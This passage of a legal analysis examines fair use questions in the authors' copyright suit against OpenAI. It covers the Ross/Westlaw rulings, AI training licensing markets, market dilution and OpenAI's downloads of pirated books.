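3. LegalEase lists four to six passages from judicial opinions under the question and labels them "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The "great" passage is usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
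4. Ross converts the memo into a form that a computer can read and trains its program to recognize which passages answer which questions.

LegalEase wrote about 25,000 of these memos. Lawyers who used Ross never saw a headnote, just as OpenAI says its users don't see the books it trains on.

However, Ross took more than wording from Westlaw. Westlaw's editors had also linked legal points to passages, and matching questions to passages was exactly the skill Ross wanted its program to learn. The OpenAI case has no obvious equivalent. A model that trains on a thriller learns a little about English, suspense and police procedure, and most of what people then ask it to do is unrelated to thrillers.

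### Why Ross lost

On February 11, 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, granted Thomson Reuters partial summary judgment, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains. This was the first US ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. Bibas had changed his mind since 2023, when he largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed the facts.

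Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the questions in the memos but differed significantly from the judicial opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable jury could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, he then applied *Warhol* and found that the use was not transformative because Ross's purpose was to create a tool to compete with Westlaw.

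The law firm Klehr Harrison (2025) describes how Bibas assessed each fair use factor. His ruling differs from the California rulings mainly on the two factors that usually decide these cases.

| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | For Ross |
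| Amount used | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Ross |
| Market harm | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |

Ross won the third factor because it had not made the headnotes available to the public. OpenAI makes the same argument about the amount it copied, so the ruling gives it some support on that factor. But that may not matter much, since Ross won two factors and still lost the case. Bibas relied heavily on market harm, including harm to a possible market for legal AI training data.

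Ross appealed before trial, and the Third Circuit considered whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair. For the appeal, Ross did not dispute that LegalEase had copied them. The court upheld Bibas's ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first decision by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

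Montgomery-Reeves relied on two findings, that Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and that it used the headnotes for a very similar purpose, and plenty of evidence supported both. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Ross copied the headnotes to train an AI search tool, and Thomson Reuters, which owned them, had already used them to train one of its own.

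At the June argument, Ross's lawyer said that the company's neural networks worked fundamentally differently from Westlaw and presented them as an example of the AI that was changing the world, according to MLex. But he also conceded that the two products were the same "at some level" to a user, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had framed the case as one about the future of legal AI and that this appearance was deceptive.

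Ross lost even though none of the headnotes' wording reached its customers and the copying therefore communicated no expression to a new audience. This outcome is incompatible with a rule that copying is always fair if the public never sees the copied text, but it is compatible with the narrower theory of nonexpressive use that Matthew Sag has put to Stein, because Sag makes an exception for significant market harm.

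The Third Circuit does not treat every rival product this way. In April 2026, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, it held that UpCodes had probably shown fair use when it put technical standards online word for word. Governments had made the standards part of their building codes, and UpCodes published them to tell people what the law was. According to Sterne Kessler, the result depended on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market. UpCodes did better than Ross, even though Ross never showed the public what it copied, because the cases differed in the purpose of the copying and the proof of harm.

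### How much *Ross* helps the Alliance

On October 8, within days of the decision, the Alliance presented it as a warning to companies like OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

OpenAI has good reason for concern. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross as a matter of law, without a trial, even though Ross's product never displayed the copied text. The court also did not treat Ross more favorably for using AI. Bibas found that the second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favored Ross because headnotes are brief, factual and often close to the judge's words. A novel deserves stronger protection than a headnote, so OpenAI starts in a worse position on that factor than Ross did.

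Authors Alliance, which supports OpenAI in this litigation, thinks the Third Circuit decided the case wrongly. In its October 2 commentary, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, it accuses the court of doing "a disservice to fair use" and objects to how the court handled merger, a doctrine that denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. For example, there are few short ways to say that a landlord must repair a stair he knows to be broken. If the first person to write one down could own it, others would struggle to state the rule.

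The objection is serious for headnotes, because Westlaw's own guidelines tell editors to generally follow the court's language. The Third Circuit nevertheless found that the headnotes had a "creative spark". This dispute matters little to Stein, since no one doubts that a novel or a long newspaper article is original. If the Third Circuit was wrong about merger, Thomson Reuters should have lost before the court reached fair use, but the court's reasoning about fair use would be no weaker.

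OpenAI's better response is that the case involved a different technology. The opinion notes that Ross's program was not generative AI and could only return existing passages. Bruni leaves *Ross* out of her study of AI training for the same reason. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made a special effort to draw this distinction, although copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test how far the reasoning extends.

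The distinction between generative AI and a search tool like Ross can help either side. A program that writes has more uses than one that only searches, so its purpose looks less like that of any one work it copied. But generative AI is harder to defend on the narrow question of whether the product can make more of the kind of work it trained on, because ChatGPT can produce a new short story and Ross could not produce a new headnote.

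Direct competition is a firmer basis for distinguishing *Ross*. Westlaw and Ross sold the same service to the same law firms, and some of those firms changed suppliers. By contrast, few people choose between a ChatGPT subscription and a Jonathan Franzen novel. The newspapers can make better use of the decision, because they say that people ask ChatGPT about current events instead of visiting a news website, which resembles a law firm's choice between two research tools. They would still need evidence that readers have switched, and OpenAI's economist looked for it among individual users and found none.

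Stein also has to consider *Google Books*, a Second Circuit decision that binds his court but not the Delaware court where Bibas ruled. Bibas was therefore free to leave it out of his analysis of transformative use, and Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* points out that he did. Stein will have to explain whether ChatGPT is more like Google's search tool or a rival to the works it copied.

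So *Ross* helps the Alliance mainly to answer any claim that training is always fair use, since it is the only appeals court ruling on the subject and the developer lost. It helps much less to show that OpenAI's purpose is the same as a novelist's, and most of the Alliance's argument about the first factor depends on that claim.

### Rulings that may come next

As of November 2026, American courts had still not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* asked Judge Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had reached different answers. A Ninth Circuit decision would carry more weight than either California ruling, but like them it would not bind Judge Stein.

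*Concord v. Anthropic* may be more informative for him than *Bartz* because it covers both training and outputs. Universal, Concord and other music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose to hold that Anthropic infringed their copyrights in the lyrics to 499 songs, first by training Claude on them and again when Claude produced them for users. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers consider neither use fair. Anthropic replies in its own motion that the training is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

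Song lyrics are a difficult test for an AI company. They are short, so a model that repeats a few lines may have repeated much of the work, and popular songs appear on many websites, which makes memorization more likely. A win for Anthropic would therefore help OpenAI, whose models have reproduced only small parts of most books. If Anthropic lost, OpenAI could argue that its own case is different.

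Lee heard arguments on October 21 and did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to the fair use defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She was less receptive at another hearing on October 30, where she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Judges often test both sides at a hearing, so neither set of remarks reliably predicts her decision. Coverage through mid-November reports no ruling.

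Her complaint about categories could also apply in New York. ChatGPT's output includes verbatim passages, summaries, new stories in a familiar style and a lot of text unrelated to any plaintiff's work. If the purpose of training depends on the output, as the Alliance argues, a judge has to know how much of the output is of each kind.

On November 4, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that the publishers may amend their complaint. The dismissal does not resolve the fair use question in the separate case over 499 songs.

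The case over Mosaic's language models is also undecided. Judge Charles Breyer, in San Francisco, has moved the summary judgment hearing from October 30 to December 18, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). He will also consider a motion to exclude the testimony of Shawn Shan, the expert who ran the authors' extraction tests on OpenAI's models. If Breyer finds fault with Shan's methods, OpenAI will probably tell Stein, though Shan's work in the two cases may differ.

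## Licensing markets and harm to creators

The Alliance's second argument concerns the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the works. The Alliance writes that "robust" markets for AI training licenses already exist, and that a developer who copies without paying harms those markets. If Judge Stein agrees, this factor could favor the authors even if no reader bought an AI-written book in place of one of theirs.

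The Alliance relies on three decisions from the 1990s. The most important is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a Second Circuit ruling that binds Stein.

### A license to photocopy

The oil company Texaco employed hundreds of research scientists. One of them kept photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly for future reference. Texaco subscribed to the journal but paid nothing for the copies, and a group of publishers sued. By then, companies could buy photocopying licenses from the Copyright Clearance Center, which collects fees for many publishers.

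The Second Circuit held that the copying was not fair use. The publishers had only weak evidence of lost subscriptions, so the lost license fees mattered more under the fourth factor. The court reasoned that copying without payment is less fair when the copier has an easy way to pay.

The parallel with AI is close. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in the case about Mosaic's models, points out that the Copyright Clearance Center now sells collective licenses for AI systems.

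The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings do not bind Stein, followed *Texaco* in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996). A copy shop had assembled book excerpts into packets for university students and refused to pay the publishers' permission fees. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, quotes the court as saying that judges should consider potential licensing revenue, especially when the copyright owner "has actually succeeded" in earning some. That reasoning helps a newspaper that has sold AI licenses more than a novelist who has not.

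*Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing Group* (1998), another Second Circuit case, is more useful to the novelist. Carol Publishing sold *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy. The show's producer, Castle Rock, had shown little interest in trivia books, but the court held that the market for them still belonged to Castle Rock. An author who has never licensed a book for AI training may therefore still be able to claim harm to a licensing market.

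### When a lost fee counts as harm

Suppose a memoirist starts charging critics $50 for permission to quote 200 words, and a critic quotes her without paying. She has lost $50 only if the critic owed it, and he owed it only if the quotation was not fair use, which is the question before the court. If courts counted every such fee as a loss, any owner could defeat fair use by announcing a price.

The judges in *Texaco* recognized this circularity and counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Novelists have long sold film and translation rights, so those fees count. Hardly any author would sell permission for a hostile parody, so a parodist does not have to pay for it.

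This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because whether a market is likely to develop still depends partly on what courts decide. Companies rarely pay for something they can legally take for free, so fewer developers will buy training licenses if training is fair use, whereas nearly all of them will need licenses if it is not. Judge Dennis Jacobs made much the same objection in his dissent in *Texaco*.

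The Association of American Publishers replies that circularity is a danger only in a "theoretical market", and that AI companies are already buying licenses. This is a good answer to the test in *Texaco*, but it does not address a further rule that the Second Circuit adopted later.

In *Castle Rock*, the court added that a copyright owner cannot keep others out of a market for transformative uses just by selling licenses in it. It applied this rule in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), where a publisher failed to agree on a price for seven Grateful Dead concert images and printed them anyway, at a reduced size, in an illustrated history of the band. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and refused to count the lost fee as market harm. The publisher had paid other owners for images in the same book, but the court said this did not prove it needed permission. OpenAI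 relies heavily on this decision, and even the Association of American Publishers cites it as an example of fair use that benefits the public.

The main weakness in the Alliance's licensing argument is that it relies on cases about lost fees in which the use was not transformative. Texaco's scientist was filing articles for later use, the copy shop was reproducing excerpts for students to read, and the trivia book had little or no transformative purpose. If Stein finds that training is highly transformative, *Bill Graham* is the closer precedent. The licensing argument therefore depends largely on the argument about purpose.

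The rulings on AI training fit this pattern. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas counted harm to a possible market for training data, but he had already found that the use was not transformative. Judges Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative and refused to count such a market. In passages that OpenAI quotes, Alsup wrote that the market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", and Chhabria wrote that its existence was "irrelevant" because authors were not "legally entitled to monopolize" it. Chhabria's refusal especially hurts the Alliance's argument because he was otherwise very receptive to claims of market harm.

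The Copyright Alliance's web page *AI Copyright Licensing* says both judges made "fatal mistakes" by ignoring evidence of an active market. But the judges ruled that the market's existence does not matter, so evidence of it cannot refute them. The Association of American Publishers makes a better criticism. The Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that judges must consider what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, and the association says neither judge did this for licensing. Even if one unpaid fee for one novel is trivial, the total across all developers and novels might not be. Still, a judge who follows *Bill Graham* would exclude those fees, however large.

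*TVEyes*, the Second Circuit case about searchable television clips, may be the Alliance's best precedent for counting lost licensing revenue as market harm. The court found the service somewhat transformative but still counted the revenue Fox could have earned from licensing. Stein could do the same if he finds training only modestly transformative. However, TVEyes was liable for showing people Fox's broadcasts, while the authors want payment for copying that readers almost never see.

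### What the buyers paid for

If Stein considers the licensing market, he will have to look at what the deals cover. An AI company might pay to train on text, to display it to users, or to get access to text behind a paywall. Only payment for training directly supports the Alliance's argument, and the brief lists a mixture of deals.

| Deal | What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI | Part of the news archive, for training | Not disclosed |
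| Axel Springer and OpenAI | Access to paywalled articles, summaries in ChatGPT, and training | Not disclosed |
| New York Times and Amazon | Summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, and training | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Getty Images and Perplexity | Display of photographs in an AI search service | Not disclosed |
| Record labels and Klay | Training of a music model | Not disclosed |
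| Record labels and Stability AI or NVIDIA | Joint work on music tools | Not disclosed |
| Princeton University Press and Cashmere | Selected academic works for AI applications | Not disclosed |

The Amazon deal is the most useful to the plaintiffs because the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for training on its articles, has sold Amazon the right to train on them. That is much closer to *Texaco* than a deal over songs or photographs. But the price also covers the whole package, so it does not show how much Amazon would have paid for training alone.

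The Getty deal is the least useful because it concerns showing pictures to users. Getty has made other deals that do cover training, according to the Copyright Alliance's Kadrey brief, and those would have been better examples.

In his brief to Stein, Sag argues that licenses "granting access or avoiding litigation" do not establish a broader market. He developed the point about access in a November 2025 article. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance cites the Google deal, worth $60 million a year, as evidence of a market for training licenses. But Sag explains that Reddit does not own the copyright in those posts and could not sue anyone for copying them. So Google must have been paying mainly for something else, such as a reliable feed of new posts.

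Sag is less convincing about Axel Springer, a German news publisher. He describes its deal as a fee for access to paywalled articles plus permission to deliver summaries, but the companies also mentioned training when they announced the deal in December 2023. Stratton, a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, suspects that developers call their licenses "access agreements" to protect their fair use defense. He also cites an expert for the music publishers suing Anthropic, who collected press statements indicating that such deals permit training. Stein should be cautious about labels from either side, since copyright owners have just as much reason to call a deal a training license.

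The Princeton deal is the newest on the list. Princeton University Press and Cashmere announced it on August 3, 2026, according to *Member News Announcements* (2026) from NISO, a standards organization for publishers and libraries. Cashmere's system lets publishers license their works to AI companies and monitor how they are used, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Stealthy Startup Promising Better AI Publishing Licensing Deals*. Its first client was Perplexity, which had also invested $1 million in it. Books+Publishing's *Princeton University Press partners with Cashmere on AI licensing* says the deal covers "selected academic content for use in AI applications", which may not include training.

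Predictions by Cashmere's co-founder, Woahn, weaken the deal as evidence of a training market. In *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, Woahn (2026) writes that training "will not become a broad, recurring revenue engine" for publishers. He expects AI companies to pay when a system retrieves a work to answer a user's question. In an interview for PubTech Radar's *Big Ideas in Publishing*, he said that training on purchased content "might be fine", while quoting it in live answers would probably require a license. Woahn has a commercial reason to favor this view, since his company profits from tracking such uses. But if he is right, the growing part of the market is more relevant to OpenAI's Browse feature than to training.

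Meta also made licensing deals after winning *Kadrey* in June 2025, when Chhabria held that authors had no right to a market for training licenses. It announced deals with news publishers that December and a $150 million deal with News Corp in March 2026, according to headlines that the Association of American Publishers cites. Meta may have wanted protection in case it loses on appeal or in another lawsuit. Still, its deals cast doubt on the Copyright Alliance's warning that rulings like *Kadrey* will destabilize AI licensing. The United States told Stein that publishers can sell access to paywalled or up-to-the-minute content whether or not training is fair use.

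Estimates of the licensing market's size are unreliable. The Copyright Alliance puts it at $2.5 billion and says it should reach $30 billion within a decade. The Association of American Publishers gives $7.47 billion, rising to $52.4 billion. The association took its figure from a forecast of sales of AI training datasets, which covers images and audio as well as text and includes customers in the car and healthcare industries. Much of that money probably goes to suppliers of data such as labeled road footage, rather than to novelists.

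### What would reach individual creators

Every seller on the brief's list is a company or institution with a large catalog, but individual authors brought the book cases. OpenAI argues that negotiating with individual authors one by one would cost too much. It cites *White v. West* (2014), in which a Manhattan judge found no market for licensing lawyers' court filings, partly because individual negotiations would cost too much.

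Books are easier to license than court filings because publishers can license many at once. Microsoft made such a deal with HarperCollins in 2024 for the right to train on some of its nonfiction books. HarperCollins asked each author for permission and reportedly offered $2,500 per title for a three-year license. This deal may be better evidence for the authors than anything on the Alliance's list, because a defendant licensed books for training.

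A licensing market can pay publishers without giving every author a real choice. In July 2025, Johns Hopkins University Press announced that it would license its books for AI training, and gave authors until August 31 to opt out instead of asking their permission first (Somers 2025, *Johns Hopkins Press Will License Its Books to Train AI*). The press hoped the revenue would help replace university funding that the Trump administration had cut.

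Carrier and Slater (2025) argue in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that most creators would receive very little from licensing. Their example is Stability AI, which trained its image generator on more than 2 billion images and was worth about $1 billion when the generator became popular. If the company had sold everything it owned and divided the money equally among the images, each would have earned about 50 cents.

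The calculation shows that a large sum can come to little per work when divided among many works, but it treats a holiday snapshot and a professional photograph as equally valuable. The result also depends on what the company is worth. The Association of American Publishers notes that Anthropic's investors were hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion in 2026, which would come to $1,000 per work if divided among 2 billion works. No company would pay out its entire value, so the HarperCollins offer is a better guide to what a published book might earn.

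The Copyright Alliance says independent creators can use collective licensing, in which one organization sells rights for many owners and divides the proceeds. Musicians have done this for decades through groups such as ASCAP, which collects money when radio stations and bars play its members' songs. Sag replies that ASCAP can divide the money because it has data on which songs people play. Nobody can reliably measure how much a given novel contributed to ChatGPT's answers, so an equivalent for AI would have to split its income roughly equally among everyone whose writing is in the training data. He thinks such an organization would pay only large owners.

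Sag's objection is persuasive for a fund covering the whole internet but weaker for one limited to books, because that fund could pay a flat fee per title, as HarperCollins did. A flat fee would not reflect each book's influence on the model, but losing it can still count as harm.

### Whether licensing can supply enough text

Sag argues more broadly that licensing "does not scale". He calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 (some 15 trillion tokens). Even then, the text would lack the variety that a general-purpose model needs. Most writing online belongs to people who do not manage their rights and would be hard to find.

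Stratton leaves aside social media posts and other amateur writing and argues that developers could easily license professional work. The Association of American Publishers had about 110 members when he wrote, and a license from one publisher might cover more than 100,000 titles. By comparison, Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used, held about 190,000. He also calculates that licenses from fifteen news companies would cover about 10 to 13 percent of the links in WebText, a collection of web pages that OpenAI built, and in two public imitations of it.

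Both can be right, because at least 87 percent of those links are unlicensed by Stratton's figures. His argument fits the case before Stein well, since the plaintiffs are professional authors and news organizations. But section 107 has no separate rule for professionals. If Stein held that lost training fees count as harm, a blogger could rely on the same principle, and OpenAI would have no practical way to pay every blogger.

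Stratton's estimate also assumes that publishers can sell these rights. Carrier and Slater point out that older publishing contracts often leave unclear whether the author or the publisher controls AI training rights. A developer might therefore buy training rights to 100,000 titles from a publisher and still face claims from some of the authors.

These difficulties matter under *Texaco* because a market that cannot work is neither reasonable nor likely to develop. But Microsoft has already bought some training licenses, so the difficulties do not justify treating all such licenses as impossible.

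### How market dilution works

The licensing fees developers would pay authors are a separate issue from market dilution, which is the effect on authors' sales when AI makes books very cheap to produce.

A hypothetical romance novelist sells 10,000 copies of each new book. Over the next year, people use AI to publish 5,000 romances, and she loses one sale to each. Together they halve her sales, although none of them copies her sentences, characters or plots, and the loss from any one is too small to notice.

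Courts normally compare an original work with one later work and ask whether the later one replaces it. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria acknowledged that this was the usual approach and that harm from dissimilar works had never decided a fair use case, but he thought the scale of AI called for a different approach. He wrote, in a passage the Association of American Publishers quotes, that a model can generate "literally millions of secondary works" with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity that went into the originals.

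Chhabria reasoned from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a financial reason to create. If AI-written books take enough sales from human authors, fewer people will be able to afford to write, whether or not those books copy anyone's wording. The fourth factor is the effect of the use on "the potential market" for the work, and the statute does not require that effect to come from similar text. He concluded that developers would generally need to pay copyright owners to use their works for training.

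Chhabria's remarks on market dilution were not necessary to the result, because Meta won. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, and other judges may ignore them. But the Copyright Office had raised the same concern a month before the ruling, warning in its May 2025 report that the speed and scale of AI output posed "a serious risk of diluting markets" for the kinds of works in the training data.

Chhabria thought AI-generated books were unlikely to take many sales from well-known writers, whose readers look for them by name. OpenAI quotes this against the plaintiffs, many of whom are bestselling authors. It is a real problem for George R.R. Martin's case. Less famous writers of romances and thrillers face a greater risk of losing sales. Kang describes a brief from entertainment unions that quotes an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that genre authors would worry about "us substituting for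 them on Amazon".

### The case against counting dilution

The United States calls Chhabria's analysis "deeply flawed". It mainly objects that he treated training a model and people's later use of it to make books as a single use. It also argues that an AI-written romance that copies nobody's expression cannot be a substitute in the sense that matters to copyright law, because no one owns a genre, and quotes an appeals court's remark that no poet can claim copyright in the form of a sonnet or a limerick. The government adds that Chhabria adopted the theory without proper briefing, and that Congress should decide whether AI requires such a large change in the law.

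OpenAI makes a related argument from *Google Books*. In that case, the Second Circuit accepted that a snippet might cost an author a sale, for example by giving a student the one historical fact she needed, but it refused to count that loss because copyright does not protect facts. OpenAI says the same applies to genres, styles and ideas, and that a type of harm the law ignores does not start to count because there is more of it. This is probably the best argument against dilution in Stein's court, since *Google Books* binds him and *Kadrey* does not. But *Google Books* did not involve a tool that writes books, so Stein could find that its principle does not extend that far.

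In its brief, Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition". It worries that the theory would spread, because, in a line Kang quotes, "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a university might scan thousands of thrillers so that researchers can study their plots. If the research helped many people write better thrillers, the original authors could claim that the scanning had diluted their market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that copyright gives Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, no right to keep noninfringing romances written with AI off the market, even if readers prefer them.

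The Association of American Publishers replies that these objections confuse fair use with infringement. An author who sues over an AI-written romance must show that it is substantially similar to her own book. The authors suing over training object instead to the complete copies OpenAI made of their books. Fair use determines whether that copying is excused, and the copying's consequences may matter even if the AI-written books are lawful.

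This reply is stronger than it may first appear. The government's sonnet example shows that nobody can own a genre, but not that a court must ignore what happens to a genre after a company copies thousands of books in it. *Ross* also gives the authors some support, because the Third Circuit ruled against a competitor whose customers never saw the copied headnotes. But the argument is hard to limit. Chhabria's limit was the enormous scale of AI output, which is an important practical difference, but a judge cannot use it to decide how many competing books are too many.

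Although Sag considers training highly transformative, he does not rule out every claim of harm from works that compete indirectly. His brief describes dilution as a speculative, collective harm that fits poorly with a law of individual rights, but in one heading he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count "in appropriate circumstances".

### Whether the copying caused the harm

Even if dilution counts as harm in principle, the authors have to connect it to the copying of their books. That is harder because they also argue that OpenAI did not need those books to build a working general-purpose model. If a model trained without those books could write romances that sell, the dilution would happen anyway, and OpenAI's copying would not be its cause.

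The authors can answer that a model trained without their books could work but write worse fiction. Their evidence that good prose in the training data improves the output supports this. But the relevant harm would then be only the extra sales that AI-written books gain from being better, and those are much harder to measure than the total number of such books. Licensing would not prevent the harm. A romance writer who accepted $2,500 for training would have the money but face the same competition.

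The Association of American Publishers cites two 2026 studies of the book market. One, by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, found that the number of e-books published each month had tripled since the release of ChatGPT, though many of those books may have hardly any readers. The other, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, found that revenue per book fell most in the genres where AI-written text had spread furthest. This is closer to what the authors suing OpenAI need to prove, but it is still a correlation, and people may have used AI most in genres that were already becoming crowded.

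OpenAI says the plaintiffs have no evidence that anyone bought an AI-generated book instead of one of theirs. Its economist, Gregory Leonard, studied sales and also examined prices for some of the books, where he found no significant effect. The plaintiffs have less evidence to counter Leonard's work because Judge Stein struck the study on AI-written books displacing human-written ones.

Leonard's results are good evidence that the plaintiffs' books have not lost many sales so far. They are weaker evidence about later models that write better fiction than the seven in this case. The fourth factor covers potential markets as well as present ones, and OpenAI has the burden of proof. If Stein accepts dilution as a legal theory, he could find that Leonard's study does not settle what would happen if every developer trained on books without paying.

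## Whether using pirated copies counts against fair use

The Alliance ends its brief by arguing that knowingly taking works from pirate sources "should weigh heavily" against fair use. It cites an old rule called unclean hands and *NXIVM v. Ross Institute*, a 2004 Second Circuit decision about a secret seminar manual. *NXIVM* binds Judge Stein, but it supports less than the Alliance claims. The authors have a better argument, that downloading pirated books was a separate use from training.

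### A secret seminar manual

NXIVM sold self-improvement courses, and participants promised to keep the course manual secret. One participant gave the manual to Rick Ross, who ran websites about cults. Ross published two reports that criticized the course and quoted parts of the manual. NXIVM sued for copyright infringement and asked the court to order the quotations removed.

The trial judge refused, and the Second Circuit agreed. But the Second Circuit held that the judge should have considered how Ross got the manual. If Ross knew that his source had broken her promise, this counted against him under the first fair use factor. The court relied on *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which *The Nation* magazine had used a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs to publish the best parts before the book came out. The Supreme Court had counted the use of a stolen manuscript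 against the magazine.

The Second Circuit assumed that Ross acted in bad faith but still decided the first factor in his favor because the reports were criticism. It also declined to follow *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), which would have helped the Alliance far more than *NXIVM* does. In *Atari*, another appeals court said that nobody can claim fair use without an authorized copy. Atari had obtained Nintendo's code by giving the Copyright Office false information.

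*NXIVM* therefore supports giving bad faith some weight, but not necessarily much. The Copyright Office similarly said in its May 2025 report that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case on its own. However, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the office thought fair use unlikely when a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing content, especially if licenses are reasonably available.

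The Alliance can argue that OpenAI has a worse excuse than Ross did, because OpenAI could have bought most of the novels in this case, while a critic who wants to expose a secret course usually can't buy the manual.

### Unclean hands

*You Can't Steal Your Way to Fair Use* (Kupferschmid, 2026) applies the doctrine of unclean hands to AI training. Kupferschmid is the Alliance's chief executive and published the article a month before the brief, as the last of four on AI companies' use of pirated works. Stein is unlikely to give much weight to an article by the head of the organization that cites it, so the argument depends on the doctrine itself.

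Unclean hands is a doctrine from equity, the body of law under which judges grant remedies such as injunctions when fairness calls for them. Someone who asks for such a remedy must have behaved fairly in the same matter. For example, a landlord who forged a page of a lease can't expect a judge to order the tenant to obey it.

The doctrine normally applies against the party seeking a remedy, but OpenAI is the defendant. To apply it here, the Alliance can point out that the Supreme Court has called fair use an "equitable rule of reason". On that view, a company that relies on fair use is asking for equity and must have acted fairly. But Section 107 does not mention honesty, and the Court used the phrase to explain why judges should apply copyright law flexibly. That does not imply that a dishonest defendant loses the defense.

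Unclean hands is also hard to reconcile with *NXIVM*. The doctrine usually lets a judge reject a request without considering its merits, but the Second Circuit held in *NXIVM* that bad faith alone does not defeat fair use. The Alliance avoids an open conflict by asking Stein only to weigh the piracy heavily. Since *NXIVM* already allows courts to weigh bad faith, unclean hands then adds little to the Alliance's argument.

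### The Supreme Court's doubts about bad faith

*Google v. Oracle* is a larger obstacle. Oracle argued that Google acted in bad faith when it copied the Java code, because Google's engineers had discussed needing a license. The Supreme Court said that skepticism about whether bad faith has any role in fair use was "justifiable". It quoted Judge Leval's 1990 article on transformative use: "Copyright is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved."

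The Court had expressed the same doubt in *Campbell*, where 2 Live Crew asked for permission to use "Oh, Pretty Woman", was refused, and recorded its parody anyway. A rule that counted the refusal against the group would discourage people from asking for permission.

In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether good faith is generally a helpful inquiry, and said the issue did not change the result in that case. *NXIVM* therefore still binds Stein, but he has good reason to give bad faith little weight. One of the *NXIVM* judges, Dennis Jacobs, had already written separately that fair use is not "earned by good works and clean morals".

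Jacobs's view is more persuasive. The four factors concern what a use does to the original work and its market, and knowing that the copies were pirated changes neither. If two companies train identical models on identical files, it would be odd to call one company's use fair because its engineers never looked up where the files came from. How a company got its copies can still matter, because a free download may replace a sale.

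### What OpenAI downloaded

The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the downloads. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) confirms part of this account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The US Trade Representative begins listing LibGen as a "notorious market" for piracy |
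| October–November 2018 | An OpenAI employee downloads books from LibGen |
| June 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| After the investment | Two more employees download books from LibGen |
| Spring 2020 | GPT-3, trained partly on LibGen books |
| Late 2021 | GPT-3.5, also trained partly on LibGen books |
| Summer 2022 | OpenAI deletes its LibGen files |

Despite the redactions, one heading still shows the authors' claim that OpenAI downloaded "millions of books without payment". OpenAI trained its first GPT model on only 7,000 books. The authors also accuse OpenAI of taking books from a second pirate source, whose name they had to redact.

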